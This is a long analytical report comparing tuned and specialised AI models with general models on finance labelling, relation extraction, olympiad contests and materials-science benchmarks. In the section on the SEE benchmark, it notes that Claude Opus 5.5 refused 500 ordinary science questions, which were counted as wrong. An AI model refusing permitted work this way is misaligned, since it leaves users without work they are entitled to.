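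A newer study, from November 2026, found a clear lead for tuned models. Liu, Huang and Yang (2026), in *Decision Models for Financial NLP*, tested Jev and GPT-6 Luna, two general models that return a probability for each possible label instead of writing text. Neither saw any worked examples. The study compared them with three finance models on the tasks that each had trained for:

| Task | Tuned finance model | Jev | GPT-6 Luna |
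|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment in analysts' reports | 93% | 79% | 81% |
| Statements about the future in annual reports | 92% | 80% | 78% |
| Environmental, social and governance topics | 99% | 94% | 94% |

Two of the three researchers helped to build the tuned models and the datasets, so for these three tasks they were testing their own work. Contamination could also have raised the tuned models' scores.

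FinBERT-Tone beat GPT-6 Luna by 12 points on the dataset of analysts' reports it was tuned for. But on PhraseBank, GPT-6 Luna scored 96%, about 4 points more than FinBERT-Tone scored in Bisharat and Hean's test. The two studies may have used different PhraseBank sentences, and GPT-6 Luna may have been trained on this old public dataset. Even so, sentences in both datasets are labelled positive, negative or neutral, and FinBERT-Tone led only on the dataset whose annotators' rules it had learned.

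Errors on annual reports also cluster where the labelling rules are hard to guess. The annotators divided statements about the future into specific and non-specific ones. The tuned model found 91% of the non-specific statements, Jev 65% and GPT-6 Luna 53%. The line between specific and non-specific is a matter of judgment, and a model tuned on many labelled examples has learned where these annotators drew it.

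### Relation extraction: small models ahead of GPT-5.4

The strongest recent result for tuning is from June 2026 and concerns relation extraction, which means identifying how two things in a text are connected. The model receives a sentence, a pair of names and a list of permitted labels. For example, one test sentence begins "After graduating from Northrop High School, Headley attended". Given the names Headley and the school, the model should return the label educatedAt. If none of the listed relations holds, it should return a label for "no relation". Software can then store the results in a database, such as one of who studied where.

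Christou and Tsoumakas (2026), in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, tuned five small open models with 360 million to 3 billion parameters. They varied the training data mix and whether each prompt contained two worked examples or none, which gave 30 tuned versions. They compared the best of these with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and RoBERTa, an older kind of model that picks from a fixed list of labels instead of writing text.

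The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, on seven general datasets. The score leaves out the "no relation" class, though wrongly predicting a relation still lowers a model's score. A model gets credit only if its label matches the dataset's label exactly.

| Dataset | Relation labels | Llama 3B, two examples | Qwen 0.5B, two examples | Llama 3B, no examples | RoBERTa | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
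|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIDS | 4 | 0.844 | 0.883 | 0.820 | 0.850 | 0.791 | 0.799 |
| CoNLL04 | 5 | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.988 | 1.000 | 0.926 | 0.919 |
| SemEval | 18 | 0.880 | 0.856 | 0.864 | 0.870 | 0.710 | 0.709 |
| NYT11 | 24 | 0.828 | 0.792 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.649 | 0.692 |
| TACRED | 41 | 0.694 | 0.647 | 0.630 | 0.645 | 0.531 | 0.445 |
| Re-DocRED | 96 | 0.743 | 0.724 | 0.727 | 0.713 | 0.559 | 0.523 |
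| REBEL | 268 | 0.921 | 0.901 | 0.906 | 0.888 | 0.684 | 0.547 |
| Average | | 0.844 | 0.828 | 0.821 | 0.826 | 0.693 | 0.662 |

The two best tuned models in the table averaged 0.844 and 0.828, but their prompts each included two worked examples, while the general models' prompts had none. Christou and Tsoumakas therefore added a comparison with a Llama model that they had tuned and tested without examples. It averaged 0.821 and still beat both general models on every dataset.

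Picking the best of many versions does not explain the lead either, because 15 of the 20 versions run on these seven datasets had a higher average than GPT-5.4. But tuning sometimes failed. One version of Qwen with 3 billion parameters averaged 0.277 because it kept answering with labels from the wrong dataset.

An earlier run of the study tested the general models on only a sample of the GIDS questions, and they appeared to win. On the full set of 5,663, the tuned models in the table came out ahead. This is still the least secure of the seven wins, because Llama without examples leads Claude by only 2 points. Prompt wording also matters a lot, since removing the list of permitted labels from the prompt raised the tuned models' scores by 13 points on average, which is more than any gap between a tuned and a general model on GIDS.

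### What the general models lacked

Removing the worked examples from Llama's prompt made the prompts equal, but Llama still had more information because it had trained on up to 200,000 labelled examples, mostly from the same datasets as the test questions. The study did not add examples or written labelling rules to the general models' prompts.

Li and colleagues found that worked examples raised GPT-4's score by 21 points on identifying names in financial agreements and by 5 points on identifying relations in company filings. The tuned Llama models lead GPT-5.4 by 13 to 15 points on average, so if examples helped GPT-5.4 by similar amounts, they might close anywhere from a third of the gap to all of it. Choosing examples for their similarity to each question, as Medprompt does, might help more than using a fixed set.

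The researchers also did little to get the best performance out of the general models. GPT-5.4 ran at its default setting, without extended reasoning, and both general models could write at most 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is enough for a label but not for working through a hard sentence first. The study left out Gemini 2.5 Pro because it rarely returned a permitted label. A plausible cause is that the model used up its 64 tokens on reasoning before answering, in which case the test's settings caused the failure.

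The general models were not the strongest available either. The researchers collected the answers in early April 2026, when Anthropic already had the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and both companies have since released better models. It is unclear how much a newer model would help. If general models make mistakes mainly because they have not seen the annotators' rules, understanding the sentence better will not fully fix that. GPT-6 Luna, which is newer than GPT-5.4, was still 5 to 14 points behind the tuned models on their home tasks in finance, although it is a cheap model and a larger one might do better.

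### Learning the labels

Several details suggest that much of the tuned models' lead comes from learning how each dataset uses its labels. The clearest example is CoNLL04, which tags each name as a person, place, organisation or other type. In this dataset, the types of the two names completely determine the correct relation. Christou and Tsoumakas found that a lookup table that never reads the sentence scores 1.000, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.926 with the same type tags in its prompt. The table scores higher because it contains the dataset's rule for matching types to relations.

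Some answers counted as errors reasonably describe the same fact as the dataset's label. A model tuned on several datasets labelled the date an organisation began "inception", the term used in Wikidata, a public database, but got no credit because TACRED's label is "org:founded". In a passage from a novel, a model labelled two brothers as relatives, which is true, but the dataset labels them as siblings.

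GPT-5.4's deficit also grows with the number of labels. It trails the best Llama model by 5 to 7 points on the two datasets with four or five relations, by 16 to 18 points on the four with 18 to 96, and by 24 points on REBEL, which has 268. More labels mean more near-synonyms to choose between, but long lists could also make the task harder for reasons unrelated to conventions. With only seven datasets, this pattern is suggestive at best.

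The best tuned model beat GPT-5.4 on both of the study's literary datasets. On PG-Fiction, a set of passages from novels, it scored 0.760 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.324. GPT-4o had labelled this dataset, and although its instructions allowed 48 relations, it invented 90 more. When the researchers rescored the answers using only the 48 allowed relations, GPT-5.4 rose to 0.440 and the tuned model's score barely changed. On Biographical, which has human annotations, the gap was only about 8 points.

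A model trained on the labels still has an advantage for users. A company with ten years of records labelled one way needs new records labelled the same way, or its searches and totals will be wrong. A model that writes "inception" where the database expects "org:founded" causes these errors even when it has identified the right relation. For that company, the measured gap between the models is the relevant one, provided the test uses the company's own labels.

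But the gap is weak evidence that the tuned model understands text better. RoBERTa, which can only return labels it trained on, beat both general models on average. If a company changed its labels, it would have to retrain RoBERTa, while GPT-5.4 would need only a new prompt. Christou and Tsoumakas did not test their single-domain models on other domains, so the study gives no evidence that the lead carries over to a new kind of text.

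Written rules can also pass on some of this knowledge without training, as the instructions from Bridgewater's experts did. A dataset's original annotation guidelines might do something similar for relation extraction. Tuning would still add the parts of the annotators' judgment that the guidelines don't capture.

### Training on a field and training on a task

BloombergGPT's specialisation came mainly from training on financial text, while the small models that stayed ahead had trained on labelled examples of a task. The difference matters more now because general models train on far more text from every field than they did a few years ago.

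*Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (Meher, 2026) makes this argument for political science. Meher compared two models that sort terrorist incidents into nine types of attack. ConfliBERT was pretrained on 33 million tokens of text about armed conflict. ModernBERT, a general model from late 2024, was trained on 2 trillion tokens of varied text, about 600 times as many as the original BERT used in 2018. Meher fine-tuned ModernBERT on 170,623 incidents from before 2017 and tested both models on later ones.

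ConfliBERT was right 79.34% of the time and the tuned ModernBERT 75.46%. Meher reports that the gap was concentrated in three rare types, including hijackings, while the two models scored almost the same on bombings and kidnappings. He concludes that tuning a general model is enough for most research in his field, and that pretraining on a field's own text adds less and less to what tuning alone can achieve as general models improve.

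But the rare types cannot account for the whole gap. They make up 696 labels in a test set of 37,709 incidents, so getting them all wrong would lower the score by less than 2 points. The rest must come from common incidents that ModernBERT wrongly labelled as rare ones, or from differences in performance on the common types. Mislabelling common incidents as rare is quite possible, because Meher weighted the rare types heavily in training, counting each hijacking about 136 times as much as a bombing.

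The result also shows that pretraining on text about a field can still help, since ConfliBERT won despite being trained on much less text. But the study has no version of ModernBERT with extra pretraining on conflict, which a two-by-two design would include, so it cannot separate the effect of that pretraining from the other differences between the models.

Christou and Tsoumakas did run that kind of test for fiction. They continued Llama's pretraining on about 80 million tokens of literary text before fine-tuning it for relation extraction. The extra pretraining improved no score by more than 0.002. The original Llama had probably been trained on many of the same novels, since they are famous and out of copyright. This is an extreme case of the rising floor that Meher describes. Pretraining on private text, such as NYU's patient records, might still help.

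Training on one task in a field does not necessarily help with another. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tests whether models can find errors in financial documents. Finance models tuned on related tasks, such as question answering and summarising, were no better at this, and their performance depended mostly on their base model.

### Cost and speed

A tuned model can be worth having even if it is no more accurate. The Qwen model with half a billion parameters takes up about 0.5 gigabytes, and Christou and Tsoumakas estimate that it labels a sentence in about 22 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card, or 180 on an ordinary processor. In the finance study, GPT-6 Luna took 600 to 700 milliseconds per request. Tuning a model with half a billion parameters took about 16 hours on one card, whereas BloombergGPT's final run used about 650,000 chip-hours. A small model can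 also run inside a company, so confidential documents need not go to an outside provider.

The price advantage has shrunk, however. Liu and colleagues paid between $0.022 and $0.053 per 1,000 English sentences for GPT-6 Luna. A company that tunes its own model must first pay people to label examples. If it needed 5,000 labels at 20 cents each (invented but modest figures), they would cost $1,000, enough for GPT-6 Luna to label about 25 million sentences at $0.04 per 1,000.

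Cost is a better reason to tune when the general model that does the job well is expensive, as in Bridgewater's case, or when the volume of text is enormous. A firm with 300,000 sentences to label would pay OpenAI between $7 and $16, so it would need another reason to tune, such as a 12-point gain in accuracy on its own labels.

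## Programming and mathematics contests: tests that the model builders did not write

In the labelling tasks, tuned models won partly because they had learned how particular annotators used their labels. Contests leave much less room for that advantage, because a program must pass the organisers' tests and a mathematical proof must be correct. Both specialised and general models have attempted the same contests over several years, so we can see which kind led and for how long.

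Most of the evidence comes from two annual competitions for school students. At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), contestants write programs to solve six problems worth 600 points in total. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), they write proofs for six problems worth 42 points in total, in two sessions of four and a half hours each. Codeforces, a website that hosts live programming contests, rates each competitor.

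### What contests control and what they leave open

Independent experts write new olympiad problems every year, so an AI developer cannot pick questions that suit its model. A model trained before the contest also cannot have memorised the answers. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, and the 2026 IMO took place on 15 and 16 July. Models trained after a contest may have been trained on the solutions, which soon appear online.

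Contests do not remove selection bias, however. A developer still decides whether to enter, how much computing power to use and whether to announce the score, so failed attempts may stay private. Some developers also arrange their own grading. The IMO has only six problems, so one lucky or unlucky proof moves a score by a sixth of the total. Because answers to contest problems are easy to check, success may not carry over to work that is harder to check.

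### o1-ioi, a model built for one contest

The clearest programming case is OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which compares three of the company's systems. o1 is a further-trained version of o1-preview, the general model that overtook Google's medical models on exam questions. o1-ioi is a version of o1 that OpenAI specialised for the 2024 IOI. o3 is the general model that succeeded o1.

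To make o1-ioi, OpenAI resumed o1's reinforcement learning with an emphasis on hard programming problems, the C++ language and the IOI's submission format. The team then designed a procedure for the contest itself:

1. The system splits each problem into its subtasks, because the IOI awards points by subtask and counts a contestant's best attempt at each.
2. o1-ioi writes 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask.
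3. The model also writes programs that generate random test inputs, and others that check whether those inputs obey the rules of the problem. The system keeps an input if at least 75% of the checkers accept it, and collects 256 of them.
4. It runs the candidates on these inputs and groups together those that give identical outputs. Correct programs should all agree, while wrong ones are more likely to differ from each other.
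5. It gives each group a score, based on a learned estimate of quality and on how its programs did on the available tests. A group loses points each time the system submits one of its programs. The team tuned these weights on problems from earlier olympiads.
6. It submits up to 50 programs per problem, the same limit as for human contestants, starting with the hardest subtasks.

OpenAI measured the effect of each addition by simulating 12 Codeforces contests from December 2023 onwards, all later than the models' training data.

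| System | Kind | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General, without long reasoning | 808 | 11th |
| o1 | General | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, further training only | Specialised | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that fail the public tests | Specialised | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full procedure | Specialised | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | General | 2724 | 99.8th |

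Codeforces ratings work much like chess ratings. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, then

probability that A finishes above B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

With the full procedure, o1-ioi should therefore finish above o1 about 96% of the time, and o3 should finish above o1-ioi about 95% of the time.

Specialising o1 to make o1-ioi raised its rating by 541 points. But o3, the next general model, was rated 1,051 points above o1, so o1-ioi ended up 510 points behind o3 (in the notation used earlier, S − G = 541 − 1,051 = −510). Someone who saw only the comparison between o1 and o1-ioi would conclude that specialising works very well, while someone who saw only o1-ioi against o3 might conclude that it was a waste of effort.

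Only 134 of the 541 points came from further training. Another 285 came from rejecting programs that failed the public tests, a simple filter that needs no special training and would probably have helped o1 too. The rest of the procedure added 122.

### The same six problems, with and without the hand-built procedure

o1-ioi took part in the 2024 IOI under the contestants' rules, with ten hours and 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 of its programs at random would have scored 156 on average, so the selection procedure was worth 57 points.

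When OpenAI later raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold-medal cutoff of about 360. The model had evidently written many correct programs that the selection procedure failed to pick, so the specialised system's main weakness at the contest was choosing between its answers.

OpenAI then gave o3 the same six problems, without splitting them into subtasks or grouping the programs by their outputs. It sampled 1,024 answers per problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had used the most computation. o3 scored 395.64, above the gold cutoff, within the normal limit of 50 submissions. The model had learned to do some of the checking itself. When it was hard to tell whether an answer was right, o3 often wrote a slow but simple program and compared its output with the fast program's.

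The olympiad took place in September 2024, and OpenAI published o3's score in February 2025, so the general model overtook the specialised one within about five months.

A few features of the comparison favour o3. o1-ioi had one live attempt, while OpenAI tested o3 after the contest, when it could have run the test repeatedly. The o3 version that took the IOI problems was also newer than the one with the Codeforces rating and had more recent training data, although that data ended before the olympiad and a search found none of the problems in it. OpenAI was about to release o3, so it had a reason to show the model at its best. But OpenAI built both systems, so it was not comparing its own model with a competitor's that it might have tested less carefully.

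o3 also had more help than a customer would get from one request. For the Codeforces rating, it produced 1,162 answers to each problem, and a learned scoring function ranked them. o3 got one problem right in only 6 of those 1,162 attempts, but the ranking found a correct one and the problem counted as solved. OpenAI had replaced the hand-written selection rules with learned ones, and it still spent heavily on each problem.

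The paper gives no score for an o3 specialised in the way o1-ioi was. We therefore know that a better base model helped more than this specialisation, but not how much the specialisation would have helped the better base model.

### AlphaProof and the 2024 mathematical olympiad

In mathematics, Google DeepMind took specialisation much further. Its AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A neural network with 3 billion parameters suggests the next step based on what remains to be proved. Lean carries out the step if it is valid, and a search program explores the most promising sequences of steps, as a chess program explores moves.

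The network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then on about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Lean. Lean had far too few problems for reinforcement learning, so the team tuned a Gemini model to translate ordinary problems into Lean. The Gemini model turned about a million problems into 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements and learned from each success. This stage used about 80,000 days of computing on Google's AI chips.

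For the 2024 IMO, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Some problems require finding an answer before proving it, so the team had Gemini 1.5 Pro suggest hundreds of candidates, and AlphaProof disproved most of the wrong ones. The specialised system therefore relied partly on a general model. For each problem it solved, AlphaProof then trained for two to three days on variations of that problem until it found a proof.

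AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving the translation, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

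That score ignores the time limit. Only the geometry solution came quickly enough to count in the real contest, so under the students' rules the two systems would have scored about 7 points. But specialised systems still led in 2024. Hubert and colleagues note that earlier AI systems could typically solve only a small fraction of the easiest past IMO problems.

### From silver to full marks in two years

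General models working in ordinary language passed AlphaProof's score a year later.

| IMO | System | Score (out of 42) | Gold cutoff | Limits | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | 29 | Problems translated by hand, up to three days each | Two prominent mathematicians |
| 2025 | Advanced Gemini Deep Think | 35 | 35 | Ordinary language, contest time limit | IMO coordinators |
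| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | 35 | Ordinary language, contest time limit, no tools | Three former IMO medallists |
| 2025 | Best result among the public models tested | 13 | 35 | | Researchers |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 42 | 29 | No tools, 256,000 tokens per answer | Three AI models, with human experts checking one answer per problem |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | 29 | Fixed time limit, no human help | IMO organisers |

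Google's and OpenAI's models each solved five of the six problems in 2025. Google's score comes from Luong and Lockhart (2025), *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. OpenAI's comes from Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), which reports that 26 of the 630 human contestants did better.

Google announced the two results 361 days apart, so the catch-up time was about a year. The rise from 28 to 35 points overstates the improvement because the 2025 problems seem to have been easier. Human contestants needed 35 points for gold in 2025, up from 29 in 2024. But the scores don't reflect the gains in speed and independence. Nobody translated the problems for the 2025 models, and they finished in hours.

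Google used only Gemini in 2025, and Luong and Lockhart give no score for AlphaProof on that year's problems. A newer AlphaProof might have done better than the 2024 version. The results therefore show that Google's general approach overtook its earlier specialised system, but not that the specialised approach had stopped improving.

AlphaProof also kept an advantage that the scores don't measure. Lean guarantees that AlphaProof's proofs are correct, while a person has to check a proof in ordinary language for mistakes. A general model that wrote its proofs in Lean would have the same advantage.

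By 2026 the contest could no longer separate the best systems. Claude Opus 5 wrote four solutions to each problem, and the AI judges accepted all 24. Two of the three judges were Claude models, which would be a concern if human experts had not also given full marks to the six solutions they checked. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that Deedy Das, an investor, gave the questions to four systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot and Axiom Math, and reported a full 42 points for each. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks.

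By late 2026, AI was proving famous open problems in research mathematics, so olympiad problems, like MedQA questions, are now too easy to show whether general or specialised systems are better.

### How general were the general models?

Google's 2025 gold medal is better described as a win for a specialised version of Gemini than for a general model. Luong and Lockhart say that the team gave the model extra reinforcement learning using data on theorem proving and multi-step reasoning, access to a curated collection of good solutions, and hints on how to approach IMO problems.

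By contrast, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote that the company's 2025 model "isn't an IMO-specific model" and that it used new general-purpose techniques, according to Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI. Sheryl Hsu, also on the team, told Scientific American that these included ways of grading answers that have no single correct form, and of letting a model work on a problem for hours. Both could be useful well outside mathematics. But the three-person team belonged to a group that works on mathematics, and started a few months before the olympiad with the aim of doing well in it. Outsiders also had no access to the model, so they could not check how it performed on other tasks.

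The general models available to the public in July 2025 did badly on that year's International Math Olympiad. According to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI chatbots claim gold at International Math Olympiad*, researchers gave the problems to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and an OpenAI model, and none scored more than 13 points. A bronze medal required 19. Grok 4 scored 11.9%, or five points, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*.

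The catch-up time therefore depends on what counts as a general model. It is about a year if adapted or unreleased models count. If only publicly available models count, Claude Opus 5 had clearly caught up by July 2026, two years after AlphaProof, although another may have done so earlier.

o3 has a stronger claim to be general. The same improvement that helped it in programming contests also raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, by 22.8 percentage points over o1. OpenAI used no special selection procedure on that test. Even so, OpenAI tracked o3's progress on Codeforces problems during training, so competitive programming was clearly one of the skills it was trying to improve.

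This matters little to someone choosing a product, because a model that trained heavily on mathematics is still general if it is also good at the customer's other work. But it matters a lot for the claim that specialised training is pointless. Reinforcement learning on hard problems with checkable answers is a large part of how these general models became good at contests, so their developers did much of the specialised training themselves.

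This suggests that a separate specialised model is most at risk on tasks like contest problems. These are public, plentiful and easy to check, so developers of general models can train on them as easily as anyone else. They can't do that with private data such as Bridgewater's.

### Where purpose-built systems still lead

Chess is the usual example of a task where a specialised system stays ahead of general models. AlphaZero, which inspired AlphaProof, learned chess, Go and shogi by trial and error and, as Hubert and colleagues note, became better at them than any human. Every chess game starts from the same position and ends with a clear result, so such a system can get as much practice as it needs by playing against itself. It also searches through many continuations before each move.

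A language model that has to choose its own moves from a description of the board has no such search program, so a chess engine should still beat it easily. This prediction is based on how the two kinds of system work, and a match between current versions would be better evidence. The comparison changes if the language model can run software, since it could then use a chess engine to choose its moves. Few paid tasks have rules as exact as those of chess, so the engines' lead is weak evidence that specialised models would also lead in law or medicine.

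Programming contests provide a more recent and more relevant result. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes specialised versions of Nemotron 3, NVIDIA's family of open models. The smaller version has 30 billion parameters and trained on 22,000 selected contest problems, first by imitating worked solutions and then with reinforcement learning. A procedure called GenCorrect then has the model write varied solutions, test them and improve them over several rounds.

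On the 2025 IOI problems, where the gold cutoff was 438.3 points, the small model scored 130 before this work, 291 after the training and 468 with the GenCorrect procedure as well. OpenAI had concluded in 2025 that o3 no longer needed hand-designed procedures, but for this much smaller model, such a procedure added more points (177) than the training did (161). A version of the largest Nemotron 3 model, which has 550 billion parameters, scored 502 after only the imitation stage of the training.

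Ginsburg then used these results to build a system for the 2026 IOI and ran it during the contest, with the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. It scored 535.4 out of 600, and the cutoff for a gold medal was 361.12. The top human contestant, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). Because the problems were new, the team could not have tuned the system to them.

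Ginsburg knows of no earlier AI system that beat the top human on a set of IOI problems. If that is right, the specialised system was ahead of every published result from a general model by that measure. But this compares the system with humans, and the reported results include no score for GPT, Claude or Gemini on the 2026 problems under the same rules. The developers of those models may have seen little to gain from entering, or may have tried and not reported the result. It is unknown whether the specialised system is better than current general models, or by how much, until someone runs one of them on the same six problems with a similar number of attempts.

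## Materials and laboratory science: who writes the test

Unlike the organisers of a school olympiad, people who write tests of scientific reasoning often have a stake in which AI model does best, because many of them also build models. Two such tests from 2026 had opposite results for specialised science models. A specialised materials model came first on a test from the team that had trained it, while general models won on a test from a company that makes general models.

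### What FrontierMat asks

*FrontierMat* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compiles 330 multiple-choice problems from research on materials such as composites, metals and ceramics. The lead researchers work at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and at Mataria Technology, a company in Shanghai. Each problem describes a real experiment and some of its results, and in most, the model must predict another result.

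In one problem, a copper alloy has a strength of 276 megapascals on its own and 367 with 0.3% of a graphene-based additive. The model has to decide which of six statements are true, and three of them concern the strength with 0.5% of the additive. The researchers had measured 406 megapascals at 0.5%, so the statement that the strength exceeds 390 is correct.

The team then specialised a small open model, Qwen3.5-35B, and tested it alongside five stronger general models.

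| Model | Kind | FrontierMat score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMat-Model | Specialised | 55.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | General | 53.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | General | 51.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General, open-weight | 47.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General | 47.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | General, open-weight | 45.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | General, base of FrontierMat-Model | 36.7 |

The specialised model scores 1.7 points higher than GPT-6 Astra. Its base model started 17.0 points behind GPT-6 Astra, and the adaptation added 18.7. With only 330 problems, GPT-6 Astra's score has a 95% confidence interval of 48.9 to 58.4, so the specialised model's lead could easily be chance. The team describes its model as matching GPT-6 Astra.

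### How the team adapted Qwen

1. The team continued Qwen's pretraining on 10.9 billion tokens of text. Nearly 80% came from 2.13 million papers, mainly on composites and on two-dimensional materials, which are sheets one or a few atoms thick. Another 20% was general text, to stop the model forgetting its other skills.
2. It used some kinds of paper more than others. A stronger model read a block of text d and answered 786 practice questions. Its margin on a question, Δ, is the log-probability it gives the right answer minus the log-probability it gives the most tempting wrong one. The value of the block is the average of Δ(after reading d) − Δ(after reading d with its words shuffled). Kinds of text with a higher average value appeared more often in training.
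3. It fine-tuned the model on 133,000 examples, about 23,000 of them on materials.
4. It added three small modules to the model, for evidence about atoms, about grains and fibres, and about whole specimens. A frozen copy of the model answered each practice problem with the relevant evidence in front of it, and the modules learned to give the same answers without the evidence. A further module combines the three.

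The second and fourth steps are new, but they may not explain much of the gain. In a trial on a much smaller Qwen model, the weighting added 0.3 points on FrontierMat, which could be due to chance, and the modules added 2.5. The team did not repeat the trial on the 35B model, so it is unclear how much of the 18.7 points came from each step.

### Keeping the test out of the training data

The team kept FrontierMat's problems, options and answers out of training, and fixed the set of problems before it tested any model. It also removed papers from 2026 onwards from the pretraining text, and a random 1% of the rest.

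However, it does not report removing the papers that the problems came from from the training text. Most of those papers were already public, and many are about composites, the main subject of that text. The specialised model may therefore have been trained on some of the results it was supposed to predict. The general models may have been trained on them too, but probably with less emphasis on this field.

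Research groups that worked with the team contributed 65 of the problems, some based on unpublished results. A separate score on that subset would show how much of the gain depends on recall, but the team does not report one.

The test also influenced the training less directly. The team designed the new steps to fix a weakness, found with FrontierMat, in linking evidence about atoms or fibres to the behaviour of a whole specimen. This leaks no answers, but it is a mild form of tuning on the questions used for the reported results.

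### How the scoring rule affects the gap

On 232 of the problems, more than one option is correct. A model gets full marks for ticking exactly the right options, half marks for ticking only some of them, and nothing if it ticks any wrong one. The prompts don't mention the half marks.

This rule lowers the scores of models that tick too many options. The problems that the team prints have four to six options each, of which 2.33 are correct on average, so ticking one option at random would score roughly 19% to 29%. Qwen scored 16.1% on these problems before the adaptation and 38.3% after it. A model that ticked only the option it rated most likely to be correct, and was right four times out of five, would score 40%.

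These problems account for about 15.6 of the 18.7 points Qwen gained. Its score on the other 98 problems, which each have a single right answer, rose from about 85% to 96%, so those were fairly easy from the start.

Qwen probably learned, among other things, when to leave an option unselected. Its training examples included thousands of materials questions in similar formats, some with several correct options. After the adaptation, it selected all the right options plus a wrong one on 5% of the multi-answer problems. GPT-6 Astra did so on 19%, and the other four general models on 35% to 49%.

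Declining to endorse a result that the evidence doesn't support is a useful skill in a laboratory, so this is more than an artefact of the test format. But the team gave the general model no worked examples and no explanation of the scoring, and either might have taught it some of that skill.

### Only the weakest model was tuned

The most important missing experiment is adapting a stronger model. GPT-6 Astra's parameters are not public, but anyone can download DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, which started 11 and 8 points above Qwen. If DeepSeek had gained a third as much as Qwen, it would have reached about 54%, level with GPT-6 Astra. The study shows that materials training can bring a small model up to the level of a leading general one, but not what the same training would do for a stronger model.

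The general models did run at their highest reasoning settings. They had no web search, which is reasonable here because a search could find the paper that contains the answer.

### SEE, a test from a maker of general models

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation* (SEE), tested 28 models on reasoning from experimental evidence. The test first appeared in August 2026, and a later version added models from the autumn. Its 1,116 questions cover chemistry, biology and materials science, and nearly all the evidence is in pictures such as spectra, microscope images and photographs of gels. The team removed or rewrote questions that a model could answer from the text alone. Answers must match the reference exactly, with no partial credit.

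Four models specialised for science averaged 25.0%, and 24 general models averaged 37.3%. The best general model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%, and the best specialised one, Intern-S2, scored 32.8%.

InternLM developed all four specialised models, and none of SEE's authors lists an affiliation with it. They work at Alibaba, or are students and researchers connected with it, and three belong to the team that makes Qwen, Alibaba's general model. SEE therefore warrants the same suspicion as a test on which its builder's own specialised model wins. However, there is little sign that Alibaba tailored SEE to its own models, because its best one came eighth with 41.8%.

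The two groups are hard to match by size and release date. Two of the specialised models have 397 billion parameters, one has 35 billion, and Intern-S1 Pro has about a trillion. The developers of the leading general models don't publish the models' sizes. Intern-S1 Pro dates from March 2026, whereas the three models at the top of the table came out in the autumn. Among InternLM's own models, age seems to matter more than size, since Intern-S1 Pro scored 16.3% and the newer 35-billion-parameter model scored 22.0%.

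SEE also lacks the comparison that would show the effect of science training. InternLM made its 35-billion-parameter model by continuing the pretraining of Qwen3.5, according to the model's download page, *Intern S2 Preview*. Alibaba's researchers did not run Qwen3.5 on SEE, although it is Alibaba's own model and the FrontierMat team started from the same family. A Qwen3.5 score of 15% would mean the science training helped by 7 points, while a score of 30% would mean it did harm. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison does not separate specialisation from differences in scale, training and settings.

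### Problems with averaging over groups

The 12.3-point difference between the group averages depends heavily on which models are in each group. The eight general models that Intern-S2 beat, out of 24, averaged 26.4%, close to the specialised group's 25.0%. The top eight general models averaged 48.3%. If the team had included only one of these sets of eight, it could have reported a difference of about 1 point or about 23.

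A user choosing a model would compare the best of each kind rather than rely on either average, and that comparison favours general models by 22 points. The four science models all come from one developer, so they cannot represent science models in general. The team could find only four because few science models can read images.

Refusals distort the general group's average in the other direction. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 500 of the questions, and the scoring counted each refusal as wrong, for a score of 30.6%. It was right on 55.5% of the questions it answered. That figure may overstate its ability, because the questions it refused could have been harder, but the refusals don't measure whether it can interpret an experiment.

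The classification is open to dispute. Alibaba's team put one of the larger models in the specialised group, but the model's technical report, InternLM's *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), says that it can be specialised further for science while keeping its role as "the general model".

### Reading pictures or knowing science

Some of the specialised models' weakness on SEE seems to come from reading images poorly. Removing the images lowered accuracy by 14.5 points on average across all 28 models. Intern-S1 Pro's accuracy fell only from 16.3% to 15.6%, so it was getting almost nothing from the images.

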